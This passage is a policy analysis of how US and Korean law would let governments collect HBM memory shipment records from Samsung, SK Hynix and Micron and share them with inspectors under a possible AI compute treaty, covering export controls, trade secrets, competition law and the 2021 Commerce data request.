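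One aim of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), was better reporting on newer customers, who might be more likely to divert chips. BIS put Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Alphabet on its first list of approved designers, so the quarterly reports leave out the companies that use most of the world's HBM. Compute accounting needs nearly the opposite, though the reports could still help an inspector with small, unfamiliar buyers.

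Companies may not be following these rules closely. A US House member has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks, according to *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* in Tom's Hardware.

#### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and closed two of the three routes for many designers. As 이 reports, fabricators and packagers can no longer rely on their own checks if the designer or its parent company is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers now need US approval or authorisation. The rule is meant to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering chips that fall just under the transistor limit.

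More designers will therefore have to identify themselves to the US government before a foundry can make their chips. That could give an inspector a better list of chip designers, but not a count of memory. Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers. Samsung also makes HBM and logic dies, so an inspector who compared memory deliveries with packaging records would sometimes be comparing two sets of Samsung's own figures.

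The rule also creates new reports on finished AI chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to the five countries named above, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An inspector could use these reports to find chips in Malaysia, for example, but the reports begin only after the memory is already inside the package.

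According to BIS (2026), the rule is mainly meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another D:5 country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the limit on undeclared clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Morrison Foerster notes that this control does not cover HBM sold separately.

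### What more could the government demand?

BIS could get much more information without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them. The Act also lets BIS demand books and records from anyone it regulates, issue subpoenas and check on goods after delivery. One of the Act's stated purposes is to fulfil the country's declared international obligations, so a treaty would strengthen the case for using these powers.

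#### Records and licence conditions

Companies that export under a licence exception must already keep records of those transactions, generally for five years. BIS can suspend an exception without notice, and it can require a particular exporter to notify it before using one. BIS could then learn of a shipment before it left the factory, whereas a discrepancy report arrives only after something has gone wrong.

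BIS can also attach conditions to a licence that require a company to count its shipments. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps a licensed chip's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. To show that it has met this condition, an exporter must add up its shipments by destination. BIS could write a similar condition for HBM, such as a quarterly count of stacks by packaging site.

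A broader rule could require a report on every HBM shipment that falls under US export law, whether or not it needs a licence. Each quarter, the memory maker would report the part number, number of stacks, buyer and packaging site. No such rule exists, and Samsung and SK Hynix might argue that Korean law prevents them from complying. But BIS has some leverage over them. Both run memory factories in China that depend on American equipment, and in 2025 BIS withdrew their open-ended permission to import it. BIS could make HBM reports a condition of future permission.

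A general reporting rule faces two legal obstacles. The first is administrative. As BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) acknowledges, nobody has to answer a government request for information unless it carries a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. The requirement usually applies only to requests sent to ten or more people or companies, but the government presumes that a request to most of an industry meets that threshold, so a form for just three memory makers would probably need a number too.

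Second, export law does not cover sales inside the United States. SK Hynix is building an HBM plant in Indiana, and TSMC's partners plan to package AI chips in Arizona. An HBM stack shipped from Indiana to Arizona would not be an export, so BIS would need a different legal power to count it.

Export rules are also easy to reverse. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that applied its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. It suspended the rule for a year that November and has since extended the suspension to January 2027. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. Being able to reverse rules is useful in trade talks, but other governments would have little reason to trust a declaration system that one agency could suspend.

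#### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could fill the gap in reporting on domestic sales. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony in order to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS uses this power to conduct compulsory industry surveys, but in 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip companies to provide similar data voluntarily.

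A survey could cover all of Micron's HBM sales, wherever the buyer was. It could probably also cover the American subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix. Since SK Hynix books most of its revenue through its US sales subsidiary, that subsidiary's files may contain invoices for stacks shipped directly from Korea to Taiwan. The production records would still be in Korea, where the US could not easily subpoena them.

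The power is better suited to a one-off study than to monitoring a permanent treaty. In September 2024, BIS proposed using the power to collect quarterly reports from companies that trained very large AI models or owned very large computing clusters. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A completed rule would still have had to serve national defence, and a company could argue that supplying figures to a foreign inspectorate does not.

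Section 705 also has weak penalties and an expiry date. Someone who deliberately refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, whereas civil penalties for breaking export rules can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2018, Congress extended the power to 30 September 2025, and it lasts beyond that date only as long as Congress renews it. A treaty with yearly declarations would need a more permanent legal power.

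### What could the government pass on?

A treaty inspectorate would need to see the records, which is harder to arrange than collecting them. Three US laws affect whether officials could share them.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the government must withhold from the public any information that companies submit for licences, reports and record-keeping, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protection also covers information that the government obtains or supplies under an international agreement, which suggests that Congress expected some sharing. But the clause is mainly about public release, and it sets out no procedure for giving a company's customer list to a foreign inspector. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has a similar rule, which allows release only if the president finds that keeping the information secret would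 harm national defence.

The Trade Secrets Act is more of a threat to individual officials. A federal employee who reveals a company's confidential business information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that an agency's regulation can supply that authority only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. BIS might argue that the national-interest clause provides enough authority, but a cautious official would want a law that names the inspectorate and the records it can receive.

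A different risk is that a competitor or journalist might request the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA exempts confidential commercial information and anything that another law requires the government to withhold. Memory makers' shipment records should qualify on both grounds, but a requester could argue that the government gave up the exemption by sharing the records with outsiders. FOIA covers only requests from the public, so it doesn't authorize officials to share anything with an inspectorate.

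The government could share totals instead of company records. That often avoids these problems in industries with many producers, but Micron is the only large American HBM maker, so a US total would be little more than Micron's own figure. In Korea, Samsung could subtract its shipments from the national total and learn SK Hynix's, and SK Hynix could do the same with Samsung's.

### What would a new law have to contain?

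Congress has twice passed laws that make companies report information for an international agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires American companies to report on certain chemicals and accept international inspections. A 2006 law does something similar for the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about civilian nuclear activities. BIS collects declarations from companies under both laws, so the agency that would probably run an HBM reporting system already has staff who prepare reports for treaty inspectors.

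An HBM law could copy much of their structure. The last column in this table is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

| Subject | What the earlier laws do | What an HBM law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Require companies to keep records and file declarations | Require stack counts from memory makers, packaging sites and chip designers, including for domestic sales |
| Sharing | The chemical weapons law permits the government to give confidential business information to the treaty's secretariat | Name the inspectorate and list the records it may receive |
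| Public access | Exempt protected information from FOIA | Exempt all company-level figures |
| Site visits | Require the company's consent or a warrant | Use the same procedure for stocktakes and audits |
| Leaks | The chemical weapons law makes wrongful disclosure a crime, including by the secretariat's staff | Apply the same penalties to anyone who handles customer data |
| Compensation | The chemical weapons law lets companies sue the US government for harm caused by inspectors | Cover losses from leaked customer or product information |

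Both laws also limit what inspectors can examine. Unless the treaty requires it, an inspection cannot extend to prices, research, personnel files or most sales and marketing data. Inspectors can examine shipment data, which are an explicit exception. The same rule would suit HBM quite well, because an inspector needs to know how many stacks went to each packaging site, but not the price.

The Additional Protocol offers a model for the declarations. Every quarter, governments report exports of certain nuclear equipment, listing what was exported, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the delivery. For HBM, Korea could report the stacks it shipped to Taiwan and the packaging site could confirm how many arrived, though Taiwan's diplomatic status would make it harder to decide who should file the confirmation.

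Passing such laws can take years. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009. A similar delay for an HBM treaty would give buyers a long time to stockpile. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a reporting law first, so that BIS would already be collecting stack counts during negotiations.

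Congress could also weaken the system while approving it. The chemical weapons law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the US version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. AI chips have military uses, so the Defense Department would probably want a similar exemption for its own suppliers. If the exemption covered memory as well as data centres, some stacks could legally go unreported, and inspectors could not tell them from diverted ones. A narrower exemption could close military data centres to inspectors but still require memory makers to report every stack they ship.

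## What would Korean law allow Samsung and SK Hynix to disclose?

Korean law would probably let Samsung and SK Hynix tell an inspector how many HBM stacks they shipped, to whom and where, as long as their customers agreed. They would have to go through the government before revealing how they make the stacks, and the law on production yields is unclear. The government could collect the shipment figures itself, but it would need a treaty, and probably a new Korean law, before it could safely give one company's figures to an international inspectorate.

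### How Korea protects chip technology

The Industrial Technology Act, which aims to stop valuable technology from leaking abroad, is the law most likely to restrict what the companies can disclose. CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) is an English translation of the text as of January 2023. The National Assembly has amended the Act since then, with the latest changes taking effect in June 2026.

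Article 2 protects "methods and technological information" that a company needs to develop, make, distribute or use a product. The information must belong to a technology that the government has designated under this Act or another law. The June 2026 amendment added the designated technologies in Korea's law on materials, parts and equipment, according to Shin & Kim's *2025년 주요 판례 및 2026년 주요 개정 법령 정리* (2026).

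The strictest rules apply to "national core technology", meaning technology that could seriously harm Korea's security or economy if it leaked abroad. The industry minister designates it under Article 9, after review by a committee that includes a nominee of an intelligence agency. The list has included technology for designing and making DRAM at 30 nanometres or below, and for stacking and testing it. The DRAM in current HBM is well within that limit.

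Under Article 11, a company must get the minister's approval to export core technology it developed with government research money. If it used only its own money, it must report the export in advance, and the minister can block the export on national security grounds. A company that isn't sure whether an export raises security concerns can ask for a review first.

A second law, the 2022 *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness of National High-Tech Strategic Industries*, covers a narrower group of "strategic technologies", including DRAM at 16 nanometres or below. Owners of these technologies need approval to export them even if the owners received no government money, so this law would probably determine what Samsung and SK Hynix could disclose about their newest HBM.

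The National Assembly also passed a special act for the semiconductor industry in early 2026. The act mainly covers funding and infrastructure, and does not appear to require chip companies to report who their customers are or give them a right to disclose it.

### What an inspector might ask for

The table shows how Korean law would probably treat each item if SK Hynix had to declare the sale in the earlier example, 120,000 stacks of HBM4 for Nvidia.

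| Information | National core technology? | Whose agreement SK Hynix would need |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stacks and part number | Very unlikely | Possibly Nvidia's |
| Nvidia's name and TSMC's address | Very unlikely | Nvidia's, if the contract is confidential |
| Total HBM output for the year | Unlikely | Nobody's |
| Average yield for the year | Unclear | Possibly the industry ministry's |
| Yield at each production step | Quite likely | The industry ministry's |
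| Stacking method and equipment settings | Yes | The industry ministry's |

#### Manufacturing technology

An inspector who only wanted to count stacks would have little need to know the stacking method. Disclosing it is more likely to become a problem during a factory visit, when inspectors might see the equipment, or in production records that list process settings alongside quantities.

It is unclear whether showing such records to an inspector would count as an export. Article 11 covers transfers to "a foreign corporation, etc." by sale or similar means. A treaty inspectorate isn't a corporation and wouldn't be buying anything, and it might read the records without taking them out of Korea. But a company would be unlikely to rely on these arguments, because the penalties for leaking core technology are heavy. The offence carries at least three years in prison, and Financial News' *National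 Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025) reported that the maximum fine had more than quadrupled to 6.5 billion won ($4–5 million).

Korean manufacturers and their suppliers are already cautious and increasingly ask lawyers whether the rules cover their technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*.

Since July 2025, the minister has been able to skip the committee's review when a company sends core technology abroad to obtain a foreign government's permit or to fight a lawsuit against a foreign company, according to Shin & Kim's *개정 산업기술보호법 시행령의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2025). Article 18-2 of the Act's enforcement decree, which lists these exemptions, does not mention treaty inspections, but it lets the minister add comparable cases. Even without the review, the company would still have to seek approval or file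 a report.

#### Production volumes and yields

A production total shows how much a factory made but not how, so it is hard to describe as a method or technical information. In May 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision on whether the design of ultrapure water systems for chip plants was protected technology, according to 변리사스쿨's *반도체 제조용 초순수시스템 설계 및 시공 기술의 첨단기술 해당 여부* (2026), which reprints the judgment. The court applied an older version of the Act, which also required information to be a method or technical information and to fall within a designated technology. A count of finished stacks would probably not meet the first requirement.

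Yields are a harder case. A competitor that learned SK Hynix's average yield would know how well SK Hynix's process worked, but not how to copy it. Yields for each production step would be more useful, because they would show which steps were hardest and how much progress SK Hynix had made on them. That could be valuable to a company with low yields, such as CXMT.

The closest Korean precedent suggests that officials might interpret the Act broadly. In 2018, Samsung objected when the labour ministry planned to release safety reports on chemicals in its chip factories. The industry ministry's experts concluded that the reports contained national core technology, because a reader could infer parts of the manufacturing process from details such as the factory layout and the monthly use of each chemical. A court later kept some of the disputed details secret.

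Monthly chemical use is an ordinary quantity, like a yield or a count of rejected stacks. So the industry ministry could decide that a detailed production record was core technology even if no single number in it was. An annual total would be much safer to disclose than a monthly table for each factory.

Article 9 of the 2023 text lets a company ask the minister whether its technology is national core technology. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore submit a declaration form with sample figures and get a decision before any inspector arrived. Since July 2025, the ministry has also been able to tell a company to apply for such a decision, and holders of core technology must register.

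#### Customer names and quantities

The Industrial Technology Act should not apply to customer names, because they are not technology. The relevant law is the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act. Article 2 of that act protects both business and technical information if it is not publicly known, has independent economic value and is kept secret. Nvidia's HBM orders would almost certainly qualify for protection.

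A company can normally disclose its own trade secrets, but the 120,000-stack order may contain Nvidia's secrets too. The order size and part number together could reveal how many Rubin chips Nvidia planned to build. SK Hynix's supply contract probably requires it to keep such information confidential.

Breaking that promise would not necessarily be a crime. The offence in Article 18(1), which the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) quoted in a case about hydrogen fuel-cell secrets, requires an aim of making an improper gain or harming the owner of the secret. A manager who gave sales records to a treaty inspector with the company's permission would be unlikely to have either aim. An inspector who sold the same records to a rival memory maker probably would be seeking an improper gain.

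The greater risk for SK Hynix is a civil suit by Nvidia for breach of contract, possibly in an American court. Nvidia could also buy more of its memory from Samsung. Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, but rarely allow voluntary ones. A legal duty to report would therefore protect SK Hynix more than a voluntary declaration would.

Korean stock market rules already allow companies some confidentiality about their customers. In July 2025, Samsung announced a contract worth about 22.8 trillion won to make chips for another company, but said it would withhold the customer's name until the end of 2033. Elon Musk soon revealed that it was Tesla. A treaty inspector would need the customer's name and the quantity more than the price.

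Samsung and SK Hynix could also break competition law by disclosing their figures voluntarily. Article 40 of the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to exchange information on prices, output and similar matters if this substantially restricts competition. Separate, confidential reports to an inspectorate should be fairly safe. A joint public table of each company's HBM shipments would be riskier, because each company could use it to track the other's output.

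### What can Seoul already collect?

The industry ministry collects information on exports of "strategic items", which are goods and technology with possible military uses. Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry designate these items and require a permit to export them. Permit applicants normally have to identify the product, quantity, buyer and end user, which is most of what a treaty declaration would need.

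HBM appears to fall outside this system in most cases. Korea's list largely follows international export control agreements, which do not specifically list HBM. US controls on HBM do not change the Korean list. Korea can require a permit for an unlisted product if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use it in weapons, but an ordinary delivery to TSMC for Nvidia's chips would not meet that condition.

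The ministry could change this under Article 11 of the Foreign Trade Act, which lets it restrict exports of named goods to carry out Korea's treaty obligations. Once a treaty was in force, officials could require approval for each HBM export and use the applications to count stacks. They would still miss stacks that Samsung delivered to its own packaging sites in Korea, because those deliveries are not exports.

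Customs officials have wider coverage but less detail. They receive a declaration for every export, listing the product's tariff code, quantity, value and destination. The code for HBM also covers other memory products that contain several dies, so officials could not reliably count stacks from customs data alone. They would have to match each declaration to the part number on the company's invoice.

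The ministry can also conduct surveys. Article 17 of the Industrial Technology Act normally requires companies to supply the data the ministry requests, but the survey must concern the protection and management of technology, and sales to Nvidia would be difficult to fit into that purpose. Article 7 of the strategic industries law looks more promising because it covers "surveys on current status" of those industries (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). Even so, a survey that helps officials plan industrial policy is a weak basis for a permanent system of treaty declarations.

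Seoul could still use its existing contacts with the companies to work out what they could report. In April 2026, the ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with companies on chip export controls (안, 2026, *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*). One purpose was to reflect companies' concerns in trade negotiations.

#### How long companies keep records

Exporters must keep their strategic-item documents for five years under Article 24-2 of the Foreign Trade Act. Customs rules require only three years for most export documents. Article 33 of the Commercial Act, a more general rule, requires companies to keep their accounts and important business papers for ten years but slips and similar documents for only five.

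Delivery notes probably belong in the five-year group, so Samsung would have to keep its notes from the rush of HBM sales to China in December 2024 only until late 2029. If a treaty came into force in 2030, the accounts might still exist but the notes might not, and the accounts would show how much money Samsung received rather than how many stacks it sold. The government could avoid this by ordering the companies to preserve their HBM records as soon as negotiations began, although it might need a new law to do so.

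#### Who could see the government's copy

Members of the public can request government records under the Official Information Disclosure Act. Article 9 lets officials refuse if another law makes the information secret, or if releasing it could harm national security or diplomacy or would seriously damage a company's legitimate business interests. HBM customer records should qualify under the business exemption. That exemption does not cover information people need to protect their health from a company's activities, which is why Samsung's chemical reports caused a dispute. A count of memory stacks would be much less likely to raise health concerns.

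These protections would also make it harder to help an inspector. Under Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, officials who handle strategic items may not reveal a company's business secrets without its consent. The article has no obvious exception for an international body. If Samsung refused consent, an official who passed on its records could be breaking the law.

The Industrial Technology Act separately prohibits government bodies from disclosing core technology unless disclosure is unlikely to harm security or the economy. Before disclosing any, officials must ask the affected companies for their views, obtain the minister's consent and send the case to the committee. This rule is Article 9-2 in the 2023 text, but the 2025 amendments use that number for the ministry's power to make companies apply for a decision.

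A confidential report to an inspectorate might not count as disclosure under this rule. Article 14, which lists the offences, defines "publicizing" to include giving information secretly to a particular person, but that definition applies only from Article 14 onwards, and the non-disclosure rule comes earlier. A court could therefore decide that the rule restricts only public releases, though an official who risked prosecution would want clearer permission.

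### How a treaty becomes Korean law

Article 6 of the Constitution gives a treaty that Korea has properly concluded and promulgated "the same effect as the domestic laws". Korean courts can apply such a treaty without a separate statute. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a local rule that favoured Korean ingredients in school meals because it conflicted with world trade rules.

The president negotiates and ratifies treaties, but Article 60 of the Constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for some, including those that restrict sovereignty, concern important international organisations or involve matters that need legislation. A treaty that let foreign inspectors examine Samsung's books would almost certainly need this consent. The Assembly normally decides by a simple majority of the members present, with at least half of all members taking part.

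The treaty would rank with ordinary statutes, so it could override the Foreign Trade Act's secrecy rules if it clearly required Korea to share the records. When two laws of equal rank conflict, Korean courts generally prefer the newer or more specific rule. Under its Article 4, the Industrial Technology Act also does not apply where another statute provides otherwise. But a promise to "cooperate with inspectors" might be too vague to override either Act.

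The government would still be wise to pass an implementing law. A treaty would bind Korea as a state, but it might not specify what SK Hynix had to file, when or in what form. The Constitution also requires a legal basis for criminal penalties and restrictions on people's rights, so prosecutors would struggle to punish a false declaration if the treaty did not define the offence. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that a private company could not rely directly on world trade rules to challenge a Korean government decision, which shows that the courts do not treat every treaty obligation as creating rights or duties for companies.

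Domestic politics could delay approval of a treaty that opened Samsung's and SK Hynix's customer records. Korea signed its free trade agreement with the United States in June 2007, but the National Assembly did not approve it until November 2011. A treaty on customer records might be just as controversial, because the two companies matter so much to Korea's economy.

### Korean companies already report to international bodies

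Korea has two systems in which companies report to the government and the government reports to an international organisation.

The first covers chemicals. Korea passed a law in 1996 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and ratified the convention in April 1997, so the reporting system was ready when the treaty took effect. Companies that make or trade listed chemicals report their quantities to the industry ministry. The government then sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can visit Korean plants. The same ministry would probably handle HBM, and it already knows how to collect commercial data for foreign inspectors.

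The convention protects some of this data by requiring less detail. For its least restricted group of listed chemicals, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year reports its output in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Such bands would be useless for a stack balance, which depends on differences of less than 1%. An HBM treaty would need exact figures, so it would have to rely more on controlling who could see them.

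Korea has some reason to trust the OPCW with secrets. For years, the organisation's reports did not name one country that was destroying its chemical weapons, calling it only "a State Party". Most experts understood this to be South Korea.

The second system covers nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Safety Act, operators of nuclear facilities must keep accounts of their material and accept inspections. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission supervises them, with technical help from a specialist institute, and Korea reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material they find, much as treaty inspectors would in a stack balance.

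This system also shows that a government may not know everything its own industry does. Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force in February 2004. While preparing its first declaration that summer, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The experiments came to light because the protocol obliged Korea to declare more. The government said it had not known about them.

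The South Korean government would find it harder to overlook millions of HBM stacks than 0.2 grams of uranium, but it could still miss a small diversion if it only forwarded what Samsung and SK Hynix submitted. A Korean authority would therefore need its own auditors, and the international inspectors would need access to original records.

Chemical and nuclear inspectors mostly want to know what a plant makes and holds, while an HBM inspector would also want to know who bought the memory. Korea could copy the reporting duties and site visits from the chemical and nuclear laws, but would need stronger rules on customer data.

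### Voluntary disclosure, disclosure to Seoul or a treaty?

The table compares three ways for the companies' records to reach an inspector.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Disclosure to Seoul | Disclosure under a ratified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Company's decision and customers' consent | Export permits, customs filings and surveys | Treaty and implementing law |
| Customer names | Only if contracts allow it | Yes, for the transactions each law covers | Yes, if the law requires them |
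| Core technology | Needs approval or a report | Seoul may collect it, but faces limits on sharing it | Could be excluded or given special protection |
| International inspector's access | Whatever the company offers | Limited without consent or a new law | Set by the treaty |
| Penalty for false figures | Little beyond ordinary fraud law | Depends on the law used | Whatever the Assembly sets |

Voluntary disclosure would be the quickest option. Samsung and SK Hynix could publish their total HBM shipments without naming customers, and they could give negotiators weekly figures during treaty talks. But they could stop reporting whenever the figures became embarrassing, and an inspector could not force them to produce the delivery notes supporting a total.

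If the companies reported only to the South Korean government, officials could compare their figures with customs records and investigate discrepancies. But other governments would have to trust South Korea, which has a strong interest in the success of both companies. China, for example, might doubt that South Korea would report a shipment that could expose SK Hynix to American penalties.

A treaty would take longest but could solve the problem of consent. If a Korean law required SK Hynix to report the 120,000 stacks, the company would have a much better answer if Nvidia complained. The law would also need to cover sales by SK Hynix's foreign subsidiaries, because a US subsidiary might invoice Nvidia. Korea could order the parent company to report those sales, and officials could check the number of stacks against the factory's production and shipping records in Korea.

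## Why have memory makers withheld customer data, and what would change that?

When the US government asked chip companies about their largest customers in 2021, Samsung and SK Hynix left that information out of their responses. The request was voluntary, and both companies had confidential contracts and customers they wanted to keep. They and Micron would be more likely to report customers' orders if the law required the same from all of them and protected them from lawsuits. The memory shortage of 2026 has made voluntary requests easier to refuse, but Washington has gained new ways to pressure the Korean companies.

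### What the 2021 request asked

In 2021, carmakers were shutting down production lines because they could not get enough chips. On 24 September, in its *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks* (2021), BIS asked companies around the world to send information about the shortage by 8 November.

BIS put 13 questions to companies that make or supply chips and 13 to companies that buy them. It asked producers about their annual sales since 2019, order backlogs, stocks and how they shared out scarce supply. For each product with a large backlog, it also asked for the names of the top three customers and the estimated percentage of sales to each. It asked buyers similar questions about their purchases, including how many of their orders went through distributors.

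Even full answers would have been too imprecise for a stack balance. BIS asked for stocks in days of supply, not units, and accepted estimates for many other figures. It was trying to find bottlenecks, which takes much less precision than finding a few thousand missing stacks.

Companies could keep their answers out of public view by marking pages as business confidential, explaining the legal basis for secrecy and filing a second version for the public, though BIS staff would still see the full answers.

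The request was voluntary, but then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had "other tools in our tool box" if companies did not respond (The Nation Thailand, *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request*, 2021). One was the Defense Production Act, which BIS uses for compulsory surveys. On the day of the deadline, Raimondo repeated that she would use the Act if necessary (Kim, Kim and Jung, *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*). She said the government needed to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them.

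### What the companies filed

Nearly all the large chipmakers replied, but few named their customers. The Japan Times reported that TSMC and Micron filed before the deadline and that TSMC disclosed no customer-specific information. Samsung and SK Hynix filed on the last day.

| Company | Customer information | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Left out | Left out inventory volumes and marked everything it filed as confidential |
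| SK Hynix | Left out | Filed very little, marked some of it as confidential, and gave inventory by industry instead of by product |
| TSMC | Left out | Filed confidentially |
| Micron | Not publicly known | Filed a brief public version, with confidential data submitted separately |

Reports differ on whether the Korean companies withheld their customers' names or filed them confidentially. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that they had provided the names privately, but the same article described customer information as excluded. Samsung's own statement, which The Nation Thailand published, is better evidence. The company said it had left out customer information because of confidentiality terms in its contracts. SK Hynix said only that it had shared information in a way that protected its customers' trust.

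Samsung left its customers' names out of its filing, so nobody outside the company could check them. Had it filed them confidentially, the US government could have shared them with an inspector where the law allowed.

Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had consulted the Commerce Department, and ETNews reported that the department had agreed to accept figures for each industry in place of customer details. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, withheld more than either company. It omitted product details and the previous month's sales, citing non-disclosure agreements.

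South Korea's industry ministry met the companies several times and passed their questions on to Washington. Hyundai and Kia, which buy large numbers of chips for their cars, consulted the government and then reportedly decided not to respond. After the companies filed, the industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, flew to Washington. Kim and colleagues expected him to ask Raimondo not to penalise the companies for what they had left out.

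#### What Commerce learned

The US Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information and was pleased with their quality. According to its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5. The main bottleneck was factory capacity, and the worst shortages were in older types of chip, such as those used in cars and medical devices.

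The department could reach all these conclusions without the Korean companies' customer lists. A treaty inspector would need those lists, because a stack balance involves matching each maker's deliveries to a buyer and a packaging site.

The department said it would follow up with companies that had not replied or had supplied less than their peers. It also planned to investigate claims of unusually high prices. KED Global's *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers* (2022) quoted an industry official who feared that the next request would cover pricing. There is no public sign that the department later used the Defense Production Act against the Korean companies.

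### What the companies are protecting

Samsung's explanation about its contracts is plausible, but the same contracts might well have allowed the disclosure if the request had been compulsory. A customer could also permit the disclosure or report its own purchases. Nvidia, for example, could tell an inspector how many stacks it had bought from Samsung.

The contracts protect information that customers consider highly sensitive. An order for 120,000 stacks of HBM4 is enough for at most 15,000 Rubin chips, which use eight stacks each. If AMD learned the size and delivery dates of Nvidia's orders, it could estimate how many chips Nvidia planned to sell and when, months before Nvidia announced anything. An investor could trade on the same figures before Nvidia's next results. In 2021, the Korean companies also worried about how to answer the US questions while complying with the disclosure rules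 for listed companies.

Memory makers also have their own reasons for secrecy. A buyer who knows that Samsung has a full warehouse can demand a lower price, which may be why Samsung withheld its inventory volumes. During a shortage, customers would be more interested in how the makers divide their output. If Google learned that Nvidia had received a larger share of its order, or a lower price, Google would probably ask for the same treatment.

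#### Fear of retaliation from China

Sharing a list of customers might also create trouble with China. In 2021, some people in China feared that Washington would use the chipmakers' answers to sanction Chinese companies. Samsung and SK Hynix had reason to take this fear seriously, since both have Chinese customers and run large factories in China. A company that helped Washington identify a Chinese buyer could lose that buyer's business and might face trouble from Chinese regulators.

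China has since shown it is willing to punish a memory maker. In May 2023, after the United States restricted chip exports to China, China's cyberspace regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. It cited security risks, but many observers saw the decision as retaliation.

HBM records are more sensitive than the data BIS requested in 2021. Samsung's delivery notes from 2024 would identify the Chinese companies that bought millions of stacks before the US controls took effect. Those sales may have been legal, but the US government might still use the names to decide which companies to restrict next.

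### Why rivals must not see each other's records

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have a legal reason to keep their sales figures from each other. From about 1999 to 2002, several DRAM makers secretly agreed on prices for large computer companies such as Dell and Apple. According to the US Justice Department, they exchanged information about sales to particular customers to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement. Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in 2005 and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron cooperated with the investigation and avoided a fine.

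Price-fixing is hard to sustain when one company can secretly cut its price to win more orders. If each memory maker could see the others' deliveries to Nvidia, it would quickly notice when a rival gained business. A badly designed treaty could therefore give the three companies the kind of information that DRAM makers once had to exchange in secret.

With only three makers, even a worldwide total could help each one work out what its rivals had shipped. Suppose inspectors announced that the three had shipped 100 million stacks in a year. If Samsung had shipped 35 million, it would know that its rivals had shipped 65 million between them. If Micron then told investors that it had 20% of the market by volume, Samsung could work out that SK Hynix had shipped 45 million.

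Until 2023, US competition authorities had a guideline on how companies could share data safely. They wrote it for health care, but other industries also used it. It called for a third party to collect the data, for the data to be more than three months old, and for each published figure to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of the figure. HBM statistics could not have met this standard because there are only three large makers, and SK Hynix alone had over half of the market's revenue in early 2026.

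Separate, confidential reports to inspectors would avoid most of these risks. The makers would still want clear legal protection, because if they shared the data voluntarily, a court might not accept the inspectors' request as a defence.

### The memory makers' position in 2026

The shortage has made the memory makers less dependent on any one customer's goodwill. SK Hynix and Samsung have sold all the HBM they expect to make in 2027, and a customer that wanted to switch suppliers would have to find spare output and qualify it. So Nvidia would find it hard to punish SK Hynix for reporting Nvidia's orders to an inspector. But SK Hynix also has little to gain from pleasing a government with voluntary reports when it can already sell everything it makes.

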